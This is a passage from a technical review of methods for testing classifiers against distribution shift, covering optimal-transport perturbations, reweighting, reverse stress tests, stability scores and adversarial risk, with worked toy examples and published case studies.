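Without other conditions, the solution moves only the records that must move, and only as far as necessary. Suppose the analyst wants to raise the median of the five toy records from 3 to 4.5. The records with values 3 and 4 both move to 4.5, and the other three stay where they are. In the wage example, everyone who earned between 1,800 and 2,000 dollars now earns exactly 1,800, and nobody else's wage changes. This lowers the median while changing the data least, but it produces an implausible distribution of wages, with many people on one wage and nobody just above it. It also defeats the purpose of the test, because the altered data contain no wages between 1,800 and 2,000 dollars.

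Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore require a continuous quantile curve. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 at the chosen levels and fit a polynomial on each piece. Each polynomial has to take the chosen values at its two ends, must never decrease, and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the original curve. The hard part is to make sure that it never decreases, which means that its derivative must never be negative. On a piece that runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, a derivative of even degree satisfies this exactly when one can write it as

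$$Z(u)+(u-t_0)(t_1-u)\,W(u),$$

where $Z$ and $W$ are sums of squared polynomials. Such an expression clearly cannot be negative between $t_0$ and $t_1$. The less obvious fact, which is an established theorem, is that every non-negative derivative of even degree has this form. A similar formula covers odd degrees. Once the derivative is in this form, finding the polynomial is a convex optimisation problem with a single solution, and standard software can solve it.

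The last step moves the records. A record with value $x$ gets the new value

$$T(x)=F_Q^{-1}\big(F_P(x)\big),$$

so a record at the 30th percentile of the old distribution goes to the 30th percentile of the new one. If the new quantile curve rises strictly, the records also keep their order, and the copula stays the same. The analyst can treat several features in this way at once, each with its own constraints.

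Smoothing affects the result most when the analyst widens a range. Without smoothing, no record would move, because the smallest change that lets a coefficient run from 5 to 65 is to permit the extra values and assign no records to them. A continuous curve has to reach 65, so some records move above the old limit of 50. How many do so depends on the polynomial, since one of higher degree can follow the old curve for longer before it turns towards the new limit. Il Idrissi and colleagues found in limited testing that degrees up to 7 often approximate the curve well. In their applications they used degrees of up to 9 and 12, which they chose by inspecting the results, and they list the choice of degree as an open problem. Anyone who runs this test should therefore report the share of records that moved into the new part of the range.

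### The fire-extinguisher test

Il Idrissi and colleagues try the method on a classifier that predicts whether sound will put out a fire. In each trial, a subwoofer drove air out of an opening towards a burning tank of fuel. The dataset has 15,390 trials and six features: the size of the tank, the type of fuel, the distance from the flame to the opening, the frequency of the sound, its loudness and the airflow it creates. The fire went out in 49% of the trials. The classifier, a neural network with one layer of 100 neurons, was correct on 95.15% of the training trials and 94.26% of the validation trials, which were a held-out 5% of the data.

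They perturbed only the airflow, moving its 0.8-quantile from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5. They chose this quantile because the network predicts "extinguished" for every trial in the original data with an airflow above 12.3, so moving it shifts many trials towards or across this boundary. To keep the rest of the distribution in place, they added thirteen constraints that fixed the lowest and highest airflows and every quantile from 0.1 to 0.6, in steps of 0.05, at their observed values.

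The share of trials labelled "extinguished" rose steadily with the intensity of the shift, as expected if more air puts out more fires. The label-change rate grew with the size of the shift in both directions. Il Idrissi and colleagues also plotted each trial's old airflow against its new one and marked the trials whose labels changed. Even small movements changed labels around 12 metres per second, while only larger movements did so between 7 and 10 and between 13 and 17.

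The stability between 13 and 17 is not very surprising, because the network already labelled everything above 12.3 the same way. The result between 7 and 10 is more informative. Some labels also changed after small movements at airflows between 0 and 5. Il Idrissi and colleagues chose not to interpret this finding, saying that the test was not designed for this region and recommending a separate test. That is reasonable, but it leaves a possible weakness unexplored. The constraints were supposed to preserve the lower part of the distribution, so these movements probably come from the smoothing, which can shift records a little even where the analyst wants no change.

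They also checked whether the shift changed the ranking of the features, using target Shapley effects, which divide the variation in the predicted label among the features and allow for dependence between them. The effects stayed much the same at every intensity. In the river model, by contrast, widening the range of the Strickler coefficient made that coefficient more important and the river's flow and downstream level less important. The order of importance did not change, but Il Idrissi and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity analysis was not robust.

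Il Idrissi and colleagues judge the fire-extinguisher network to be globally robust. The stable feature importances give little support for this, because a classifier can change many labels while relying on its features in the same proportions as before. In this test, the label-change rate rose with the shift but the importances did not change. Il Idrissi and colleagues also set no limit in advance for how many labels could change before the network failed. The local result is more useful, because it shows that predictions for airflows near 12 metres per second deserve less trust than the accuracy of 94% suggests.

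### Adding a constant to every record

In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes also look for the nearest distribution in the 2-Wasserstein distance, but they fix averages instead of quantiles. Let $\Phi$ be the quantity whose average the analyst wants to set, and $t$ the target. Monteiro and Loubes prove that the optimal method treats each record separately. A record $y$ moves to the point $x$ that minimises

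$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2-\lambda\,\Phi(x).$$

The first term is the penalty for moving the record. The second term reduces that penalty by $\lambda$ for each unit of $\Phi$ that the record contributes towards the target. The analyst uses the same $\lambda$ for all records and adjusts it until the average of $\Phi$ equals $t$.

When the target is the mean of feature $j$, $\Phi(x)$ is simply $x_j$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_j$ to zero gives

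$$2(x_j-y_j)-\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_j=y_j+\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The derivatives for the other features give $x_k=y_k$, so those features don't change. The shift in feature $j$ doesn't depend on the original value $y_j$, so it is the same for every record and must equal the target mean minus the original mean.

The same result follows without calculus. If the records move by amounts that average 1, the average of the squared amounts is 1 plus the variance of the amounts, so it is smallest when all the amounts are equal and the variance is zero. For example, adding 1 to each of the toy records raises their mean from 3 to 4, with an average squared distance of 1. Moving the record with value 5 to 10 and leaving the other four alone raises the mean by the same amount, but the average squared distance is 5. The result depends on the squaring, because the average plain distance is 1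 for both changes and would give no reason to prefer either.

The simple upward shift of the toy data described earlier is therefore optimal by this standard. It changes one label in five, that of the record with value 3, and gives a share of 0.60. Reweighting to the same mean changed no labels and gave a share of about 0.72. The shift also creates a record with value 6, a value that does not occur in the data, so no observation supports the classifier's label for it.

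The same theorem covers other targets, such as setting a feature's mean and variance together. The optimal method then multiplies every value by one constant and adds another. In the toy data, multiplying each value's distance from 3 by about 1.22 keeps the mean at 3 and raises the variance from 2 to 3. The new values are 0.55, 1.78, 3, 4.22 and 5.45. No record crosses the threshold, so the share of label 1 remains 0.40, whereas reweighting to the same variance raised it to 0.46.

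Monteiro and Loubes also prove that, as the number of records grows, the distribution of the altered dataset approaches the one that the method would give for the whole population. The method takes little computation, since the amount grows in proportion to the number of records and the number of stressed features. For most classifiers, producing the new labels will probably take longer than moving the records.

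### Incomes and clothing

The first test uses a version of the Adult income data with 48,842 records and 37 features. Monteiro and Loubes trained gradient boosting, decision tree, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes classifiers on 80% of the records. They then moved the remaining 20% to new feature values, using the same scale of 21 stress levels that Bachoc and colleagues used for reweighting.

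Stressing age or education changed nearly 10% of the predicted labels. More education raised the share of predicted high earners throughout, and greater age raised it until the mean age was close to 50. Capital gain was the most influential feature for naive Bayes, which Monteiro and Loubes find natural because a large gain is obvious evidence of a high income.

When the method was also used to brighten images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, almost 20% of the predicted labels changed. This result is easier to judge than the one for incomes. A brightened picture of a shirt still shows a shirt, so a classifier that got the original right and then changes its label has made a mistake. An older person, by contrast, may really be more likely to have a high income, so a changed label there is no sign of a fault. However, pixels have a maximum brightness,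 and values above it have to be reduced to that maximum, so the pixels no longer all change by the same amount.

These differences between features and their surroundings also help to explain why, in the earlier comparison, longer working hours had a larger effect under reweighting by entropic projection. This is probably because reweighting towards people who work long hours also gives more weight to their other characteristics, such as better-paid occupations, while adding hours to everyone leaves their occupations unchanged. For age, the two curves estimate different things, although Monteiro and Loubes prefer their own as more realistic. The reweighted curve estimates how many high earners the classifier would predict in an older population with its own mix of education and occupations, which is what a lender whose customers are getting older needs to know. The transport curve estimates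 how many it would predict if the same people had higher ages in their records and nothing else were different, which is what someone needs to know if they suspect the classifier of relying too heavily on age.

### Values that cannot occur

Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge that their method produces new individuals, but say the projection ensures that the new distribution is not an outlier. Minimizing the Wasserstein distance keeps the total movement as small as the target allows, but doesn't ensure that each new record is possible. In the Adult data, for example, most people have no capital gain. A higher mean gain would in reality come from a few people with large gains, but the method adds the same amount to everyone's gain. Lowering the mean is worse because it gives most people a negative capital gain, even though the dataset records losses in a separate feature. Adding a constant to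 education levels at the top of the scale also produces values that correspond to no qualification.

Quantile constraints give the analyst more control over the new values. In the fire-extinguisher test, fixing the lowest and highest airflows kept every new airflow value inside the observed range. The combinations of feature values can still be unrealistic. The sound creates the airflow, so the apparatus may be unable to produce more airflow at the same frequency, loudness and distance.

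How realistic it is to move one feature by itself depends on what the shift represents. If the airflow meter has drifted and now reads too high, the classifier will receive records with a high airflow and an unchanged frequency. Likewise, if the hospital's scanner adds a fixed amount to every reading, adding that amount to every record reproduces the fault exactly. If the shift represents a change in the world, such as an ageing population, other features will change too, and moving one feature by itself gives a poor forecast.

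The type of classifier also affects the test's results once records move outside the range of the training data. A decision tree splits each feature at thresholds within that range, so raising a value further above the highest threshold does not change the label. A linear classifier's score keeps changing as the value rises. Two classifiers that agree on every record in the test set can therefore disagree once the records leave the observed range. The test can reveal such disagreement, but a flat curve for a tree at high stress levels is weak evidence that its labels there are sensible.

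### Categories

Both methods assume that a feature is numerical and that the distances between its values are meaningful, which is not true of features such as occupation or fuel type. Suppose a dataset codes married applicants as 1 and unmarried ones as 0, and half of them are married. To raise the mean to 0.6, the mean-constrained method adds 0.1 to every value, giving 0.1 and 1.1. These values don't correspond to any marital status, and a decision tree that splits this feature at 0.5 would give every applicant the same label as before. The analyst could instead change a fifth of the unmarried applicants to married, but the method does not determine which ones. Reweighting can easily raise the mean to 0.6 by giving married applicants more weight.

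Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, propose a way to move a categorical feature to new values without putting its categories in an arbitrary order. They designed it to find a person's counterpart in another group, such as the male counterpart of a female nurse, but present it as more widely applicable. They first train a model to predict the category from the record's other features, then replace the category with the predicted probabilities. In a German credit dataset, for example, they group loan purposes into cars, equipment and other. For one car loan, the model predicts 46.8% for cars, 24.1% for equipment and 29.1% for other.

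Transport can move probabilities because they are numbers. In one version of the method, Fernandes Machado and colleagues convert them to logarithms of ratios, assume that these follow a normal distribution in each group, and use the known formula for optimal transport between two normal distributions. If the groups differ only in their averages, the formula again adds the same constant to every record. This multiplies each category's probability by a fixed factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the factor is 2 for equipment and 1 for the others. The car loan's probabilities become 37.7%, 38.8% and 23.5%. The usual rule assigns the category with the largest probability, so the car loan becomes an equipment loan. A loan with a strong prediction for cars would have remained a car loan. The method thus gives a principled way to choose which records change category, because it changes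 those whose other features already make the new category plausible.

The method's weak point is the model that supplies the probabilities. A simpler model that used only three numerical features gave the same car loan a probability of 40.9% for cars and 42.4% for equipment. The largest-probability rule would therefore turn it into an equipment loan even without a shift. Anyone who uses this method to test a classifier should first convert the categories to probabilities and back without a shift, and count the label changes that the conversion alone causes.

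### Preprocessing

Many classifiers receive standardised features, computed by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the analyst moves the records and then standardises them again, the shift disappears. In the toy data, adding 1 to every value also raises the mean by 1, so the standardised values do not change and the share of label 1 stays at 0.40. Monteiro and Loubes avoid the problem by choosing classifiers that are insensitive to the scale of their features. They say the analysis would be compromised for algorithms that require standardisation before training.

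That restriction looks stricter than necessary. The analyst can treat the standardisation as part of the fixed classifier and keep using the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The classifier then receives the full shift, and the toy share rises to 0.60. The right choice depends on how the system standardises records in use. If it recalculates the mean for each new batch, it cancels a constant shift, and the test should reproduce that.

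### When a moved record has a true label

Monteiro and Loubes report predictions but no measure of error, because moved records have no observed outcomes. This restriction is right when the analyst has changed an applicant's age or income, but too strict when the change represents a faulty instrument. A scanner that reads too high doesn't change a patient's illness, so each record keeps its true label and the analyst can calculate an error rate. The analyst can also do this for the brightened images of clothes, as long as a person could still recognise the clothes.

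When a simulation is available, an engineer can also run it on the moved records to obtain the correct output. Il Idrissi and colleagues did this with their river model, which gives the highest water level of the year. Running a detailed simulation many times can be slow, so engineers often train a faster model to imitate it. Il Idrissi and colleagues trained a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons on 500,000 simulated records. It explained 99.5% of the variance in the water level on both the training data and 50,000 further records.

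They then widened the range of the Strickler coefficient while shifting some quantiles of the river's flow, length and upstream level. In the simulation, the average water level and the range containing the middle 95% of outcomes hardly changed, but the highest level rose steeply as the coefficient's range grew. In the model, water depth is proportional to the coefficient raised to the power −3/5, so a fall from 20, the lowest value in the original data, to 5 multiplies the depth by about 2.3. Few records get such low values, so only the extreme floods change.

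The neural network reproduced the average, the spread and the middle 95%, but its highest water level barely changed with the wider range. Il Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it to study rare events, which matter most for a site beside a river. Validation on records from the original distribution had not revealed the problem, and reweighting those records could not have done so, because none had a coefficient below 20.

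## Searching for the smallest shift that defeats the classifier

Reweighting and transport both require the analyst to choose how large a shift to test, usually with little evidence. A lender may know that its applicants are getting older without knowing whether their mean age will rise by two years or ten. It can more easily say what result it would not accept, such as an error rate of 40%. A different kind of test therefore starts from an unacceptable result and searches for the smallest shift that produces it.

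Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that engineers can set a tolerable loss from past data and knowledge of their field, whereas people have little feel for the size of a distribution shift. They compare the approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where the causal claim was credible because an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain the link.

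Finance has a similar practice called reverse stress testing. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority requires certain firms to test their business plans to the point of failure (*Reverse stress testing*, 2015). In *Reverse sensitivity testing* (2018), Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas adapted the idea to sensitivity analysis of insurance models. They set an unacceptable output, find the distribution closest to the original that produces it, and see which features' distributions have changed.

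### The smallest shift in the toy data

Suppose it would be unacceptable for the toy classifier's share of label 1 to rise from its baseline of 0.40 to 0.60. With transport, one more record has to reach the threshold of 4, and the nearest has value 3. Moving it to 4 gives a squared distance of 1, or 0.2 averaged over the five records. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of this average, about 0.45. Adding 1 to every record produces the same share but gives a 2-Wasserstein distance of 1.

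With reweighting, the two records labelled 1 need a total weight of 0.60. Pesenti and colleagues show that the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from multiplying the weights of all records with the same outcome by the same factor. The records with values 4 and 5 therefore get weights of 0.30 each, and the other three get about 0.133 each. The divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.081.$$

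The uneven weights in the first example gave the same share at a divergence of 0.105. The new weights raise the feature's mean from 3 to 3.5. In a dataset with many features, Pesenti and colleagues would take a large change in a feature's distribution as a sign that the output is sensitive to that feature. As with the earlier reweighting curves, correlation can make a feature that the classifier ignores look influential.

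The unacceptable result can also be a full distribution of outputs instead of a single share. In *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2024) look for data close to the original whose outputs match a target distribution.

### Reweighting towards the errors

Namkoong and colleagues define a model's stability as the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence at which its average loss reaches a threshold $r$. The solution is the entropic projection described earlier, with the loss in place of a feature, so records with a higher loss get more weight.

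Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. If $D$ is the smallest divergence that overturns a finding, the s-value is $e^{-D}$, so a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to overturn it. They designed it for statistical conclusions, such as whether a treatment has a positive effect, but it also applies to the amount by which an error rate falls short of a threshold. The toy shift has an s-value of $e^{-0.081}$, or about 0.92. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating any s-value above 0.6 as a sign of instability.

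If the loss only records whether each label is right or wrong, the measure has a serious weakness. All errors then get the same weight, and the smallest divergence is

$$r\log\frac{r}{e}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-e},$$

where $e$ is the current error rate. Two classifiers with the same error rate therefore get the same score, even if one makes its errors evenly across the population and the other makes nearly all of them on elderly people. For such a loss, the score contains no information beyond the error rate itself.

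Both papers address this by restricting the shift to certain features. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's variable-specific s-value lets the distribution of a chosen feature change but keeps the distribution of everything else, given that feature, fixed. The weights then depend on the average loss at each value of the feature. For example, if a classifier errs on 10% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones, no change in the proportions of the two groups can raise its error rate to 40%, so the s-value for that threshold is 0. In data on 722 participants in a US employment programme, Gupta and Rothenhäusler tested seven features and found that shifting any one of five of them, including age and education, could reverse the sign of the programme's estimated effect.

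Namkoong and colleagues tried the restricted version on three classifiers that predict whether a low-income American visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They trained the classifiers on 396 features from a 2015 health survey but allowed shifts in only ten core features, such as education, working hours and home visits by health professionals. A separate model used these ten features to estimate each person's chance of a wrong prediction. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the current rate. In the table, the third column comes from the formula above, and the fourth shows their results.

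| Classifier | Error rate in 2015 | Smallest divergence, any reweighting | Smallest divergence, core features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The three classifiers look equally stable without the restriction, but LightGBM is the least stable with it, despite having the lowest error rate. Its performance did fall substantially on survey data from later years, while that of the other two did not. Namkoong and colleagues traced the problem to the number of home visits, which LightGBM relied on too heavily and whose distribution changed a great deal.

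The scores separated the other two less well. The random forest scored much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, but on the later data it performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

### Allowing records to move as well

Because these measures only reweight records, they miss a scanner that reads too high. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine reweighting and transport in one search. Let $x_i'$ be the new position of record $i$, and $v_i$ its new weight divided by its old one, so that the $v_i$ average 1. The cost of a shift is

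$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\theta_1 v_i\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^2+\theta_2\,(v_i\log v_i-v_i+1)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes the squared distance that each record moves. The second term averages to the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old ones. The stability score is the smallest total penalty at which the average loss reaches the threshold $r$, so a higher score means a more stable classifier. Every record keeps its true label.

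The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the penalties for moving records and for changing their weights, respectively. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, records cannot move, and the score reduces to the measures of Namkoong and colleagues and of Gupta and Rothenhäusler. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, the weights cannot change. Blanchet and colleagues keep $1/\theta_1+1/\theta_2$ constant, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

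A search over all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but Blanchet and colleagues prove that an equivalent problem, the dual, needs much less work. When the loss counts errors, it is a search for a single number $h$, which one can think of as the value of causing one error. Let $d_i$ be the squared distance from record $i$ to the nearest point where the classifier would get it wrong, with $d_i=0$ if the classifier already does. Moving the record there is worthwhile only if $h$ exceeds the cost $\theta_1 d_i$, so the net gain is $g_i(h)=\max(h-\theta_1 d_i,\,0)$. The stability score is then

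$$\max_{h\ge 0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{g_i(h)/\theta_2}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The best $h$ also gives the most damaging distribution, in which record $i$ has weight proportional to $e^{g_i(h)/\theta_2}$. Records that are already misclassified gain the most weight. Correctly classified records near the decision boundary move just across it. All other records stay where they are and lose weight.

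The toy data show how the prices affect the result. The target is again a 0.60 share of label 1, so the search counts predictions of label 1 instead of errors.

| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Cost of moving only | Cost of reweighting only | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

The shift with the smallest total penalty changes only the weights under the first pair of penalties, but changes both weights and feature values under the second. In the second case, if each toy record stands for many people, about 77% of the weight at value 3 moves to value 4, and the weight of the people already at 4 and 5 increases by about 15%.

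Blanchet and colleagues compared the stability of neural networks trained in three ways to predict incomes, while varying how much moving and reweighting records each counted towards the size of a shift. Adversarial training, which uses records moved so as to raise the loss, gave the most stable network when moving records counted little. A method that emphasises records with a high loss gave the most stable network when reweighting counted little. Both methods beat ordinary training. This is a useful check because each method prepares the network for one of the two kinds of change.

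However, the method's main weakness is that it needs penalties for moving and reweighting records. The analyst no longer has to choose the size of the shift, but has to decide how much movement is as bad as a given amount of reweighting. Blanchet and colleagues prefer to balance the two, which in a synthetic example avoided both extreme weights on a few records and large movements of many. This sensible preference doesn't determine the penalties, and the balance changes with the units of the features.

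Finding the most damaging position for each record can also be hard. For neural networks and other nonlinear models, Blanchet and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly moving the record in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If this search misses a nearby point that would cause an error, the score makes the classifier look more stable than it is.

### One feature, a group of features, or the original labels

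To test one feature, Blanchet and colleagues make the cost of changing any other feature infinite. To test a group, the analyst uses the sum of the squared changes in the group's features as the cost and keeps the cost of changing any other feature infinite. A group's score cannot be higher than that of any of its members, because every shift available to the member is also available to the group.

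This limits movement to the feature, but the search can still reweight whole records unless $\theta_2$ is infinite. With a finite $\theta_2$, even a feature that the classifier ignores gets a finite score, equal to the cost of reaching the threshold by reweighting alone. Setting $\theta_2$ to infinity tests only the classifier's response to the feature.

The score also depends on errors, and the toy data showed that labels can change while the error rate falls. To test for label changes instead, the analyst can replace each record's true label with the classifier's original prediction, so this version needs no true labels. Every record then starts with a loss of zero, and the average loss becomes the weighted label-change rate. Reweighting alone can never reach the threshold, because it changes no predictions.

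The smallest shift can differ greatly between the two versions. In the toy data, the record with value 4 lies exactly on the threshold, so lowering it by any amount changes its label. A label-change rate of 0.20 therefore requires a distance of almost zero, while raising the share of label 1 by 0.20 through transport requires a distance of 0.45.

### Incomes, health insurance and COVID-19 deaths

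Blanchet and colleagues applied the one-feature test to three prediction tasks, using a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. They set the threshold at an error rate of 40%, with $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.25$.

In the first task, the two classifiers predicted whether working Californians earned more than $50,000 a year. Blanchet and colleagues used 2,000 census survey records for training, 2,000 for the stability test and 5,000 for comparing remedies. The neural network was 82% accurate and the other classifier 83%, but the neural network was more sensitive to its features. Both were notably sensitive to the feature that marks a person as American Indian. When Blanchet and colleagues checked accuracy by racial group, they found that the neural network was right for only 72% of people in the group where it was least accurate.

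They next tried adversarial training that altered only the American Indian feature. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group markedly, and by more than adversarial training that altered all the racial features. This is good evidence that the test is useful, because they had chosen the feature using a score other than accuracy in that group.

The meaning of the sensitivity to this feature is less clear. With these penalties and an error rate of 18%, the formula for the score implies that $h$ is at most about 0.28. If the data code the feature as 0 or 1, changing it completely carries a penalty of 1, so the smallest shift never does that and can only use fractional values, which no real person has. It also leaves the other racial features unchanged, although changing someone's recorded race would normally change one of those too. The test probably shows that the classifiers give this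 feature a large weight, not what would happen if more American Indians applied.

The second task was to predict whether low-income Californians under 65 had public health insurance, using the same numbers of records as the first. As before, the American Indian feature was among the most sensitive, and training against shifts in it gave the largest improvement for the worst-served group. This time, the neural network was less sensitive to its features than the logistic regression. Blanchet and colleagues take this to mean that sensitivity depends on the task and the model.

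A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the two classifiers started with different error rates. The neural network was 71% accurate and the logistic regression 67%, so their error rates started 11 and 7 percentage points below the 40% threshold. Reweighting alone would raise them to the threshold with shifts of about 0.007 and 0.003, and no feature can score higher than that. A fairer way to compare classifiers with different accuracies would be to set the threshold at a fixed increase in each one's error rate, or to use the label-change version.

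The third task was to predict deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil from 29 features, with half of the records used for training and half for evaluation. Both classifiers were very sensitive to age, which is not a fault in itself because age is a major risk factor for death from COVID-19. But the logistic regression also had a low macro F1 score for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, despite high accuracy in both groups. The macro F1 score weights deaths and survivals equally, so a classifier cannot score well by always predicting the more common outcome. Blanchet and colleagues concluded that the classifier was predicting survival for the young and death for the old, mostly regardless of their symptoms. Training a separate logistic regression for each age group substantially improved the macro F1 score for both groups.

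### Whether the worst shift could happen

The main objection to these tests is that the most damaging shift may never occur, because populations don't change in order to defeat a classifier. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical example in which the decision to order a test can shift. Even with moderate limits on the shift, the worst case is that doctors always test healthy patients and never test sick ones. A classifier that fails under those conditions may still work well in any real hospital.

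Even if the smallest damaging shift never happens, finding it guarantees that no smaller shift of the kind the search allowed can push the error rate to the threshold in the data tested. If that shift is large, the result is reassuring, provided that the search allowed the right kinds of shift and actually found the smallest one. If it is small, the analyst still has to judge whether it is plausible, so these tests are better suited to finding candidate weaknesses than to rejecting classifiers.

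Another reply is to exclude implausible shifts from the start. *Parametric Robustness Sets* describes shifts by a few parameters and suggests that experts adjust the parameters' limits until only plausible shifts remain. This makes the worst case more informative, but the guarantee no longer covers shifts the experts failed to imagine. Namkoong and colleagues made the same trade-off when they limited the search to core features.

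A search may be unnecessary if the analyst knows which change to expect. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study how a fixed classifier's share of positive labels varies with the proportion $\pi$ of people who belong to a certain group. Suppose a lender's classifier accepts 80% of applicants outside the group and 40% of those inside it, and nothing else about the two groups changes. The overall acceptance rate is then $0.8-0.4\pi$, which falls to 50% when the group makes up 75% of applicants. If the lender considers a 50% rate unacceptable, it can compare that 75% with its own forecasts of the group's share.

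## Perturbing each record separately: adversarial attacks and random noise

The tests described so far measure effects on a population, and their curves of acceptance rates can't show whether the decision about one person would change. An insurer whose classifier rejects an applicant may have to defend that decision. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, point out that it would help the insurer to show that slightly different information about the applicant would have led to the same decision.

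Sometimes a person changes a record deliberately. Someone who lies on a loan application, for example, alters one record in whatever way will get it accepted, while the rest of the population stays the same. Research on adversarial robustness covers this situation, mostly with images, where changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network give a wrong label. To test a classifier, researchers limit how far a record may move and search within that limit, called the budget, for a move that changes the record's label.

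### Adversarial risk

The adversarial risk is the proportion of records for which such a move exists. With a budget of $\epsilon$, it is

$$A(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq f(x_i)\}.$$

The table applies this to the toy data with a budget of 1, and compares it with moving every record by the same amount.

| Value | Label | Values within budget | Can the label change? | Label if all values rise by 1 | Label if all values fall by 1 |
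|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 to 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 to 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 to 6 | No | 1 | 1 |

Two of the five labels can change, so the adversarial risk is 0.40. Shifting every record by 1 in the same direction changes only one label, but an attacker can change both by moving the record at 3 up and the record at 4 down. If each moves by 1, they swap values, as described earlier, which leaves the feature's distribution and the share of label 1 unchanged.

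In a distribution test, the analyst applies one rule, such as raising the mean age, to the whole dataset. An attacker instead chooses a separate change for each record in order to change its label. The usual attack can also alter every feature at once, such as all the pixels of an image, whereas a distribution test usually alters one feature or a chosen group. A distribution test shows how the labels respond to a particular shift, while adversarial risk measures how many labels could change, without measuring how likely those changes are.

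Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that researchers have not settled on one definition of adversarial risk. The most common definition counts errors by comparing the label after the move with the true label instead of the original prediction. If the true labels of the toy records are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, this definition also gives 0.40, because the classifier already mislabels the record at 3 and an attacker can make it mislabel the record at 4.

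Counting errors in this way assumes that a record keeps its true label when it is perturbed. Even the best possible classifier can then have a positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog explain that the risk can be zero only if records with different true labels lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart. As with transport, the assumption suits altered images better than altered incomes. Counting changes in the predicted label avoids the assumption but includes changes that may be correct. Every useful classifier has a boundary where its predicted label changes, and any record near that boundary adds to the risk.

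### The link to distribution shift

Although an attacker treats each record separately, the moved records together form a new distribution. To describe which distributions an attacker can reach, researchers use a version of the Wasserstein distance that depends on the longest move instead of the average one:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\,\lVert U-V\rVert .$$

As before, $U$ follows $P$, $V$ follows $Q$, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing them. The essential supremum is the largest distance between paired points, ignoring a set of pairs with probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes two distributions as within $\epsilon$ of each other if moving each point of the first by at most $\epsilon$ can produce the second.

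The worst average loss over all distributions within this distance equals the average of the records' individual worst losses:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(x')\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(x')\Big].$$

The proof has two parts. Moving each record to its own worst point produces a distribution within the allowed distance, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Every distribution within that distance comes from moving each record by at most $\epsilon$, and no record can then have a higher loss than at its own worst point, so the left side is also no larger than the right.

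*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values, including a count of errors. Pydi and Jog prove a more general version and deal with the possibility that the set of points an attacker can exploit has no well-defined probability. This cannot happen with a finite dataset. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) writes adversarial risk in this way, as ordinary risk under a shifted distribution.

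Suppose a lender has verified that 95% of its applicants would keep their labels under any change of up to $1,000 in their recorded income. Then, by the equality, no shift that moves each income by at most $1,000 can change more than 5% of the labels, or change the share of accepted applicants by more than five percentage points. This holds whether the shift comes from rounding, a small tax reform or deliberate lies, and the lender doesn't need to know which incomes will change or in which direction. Because the limit covers every such shift, it can be loose for a particular one. In the toy data it allows 40% of the labels to change, while a common shift of the same size changes 20%.

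The guarantee doesn't limit how much the share can change when the mix of records changes. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are 30 years old and half are 60, and the classifier accepts everyone over 45. With a budget of 10 years, no label can change, so the adversarial risk is zero. But if 90% of next year's applicants are 60, the share accepted rises from 50% to 90%. The guarantee doesn't apply because turning the old distribution into the new one means moving some of its weight by 30 years, more than the budget allows. The distance $W_\infty$ would be 30 years even if the share of 60-year-olds changed by only one percentage point.

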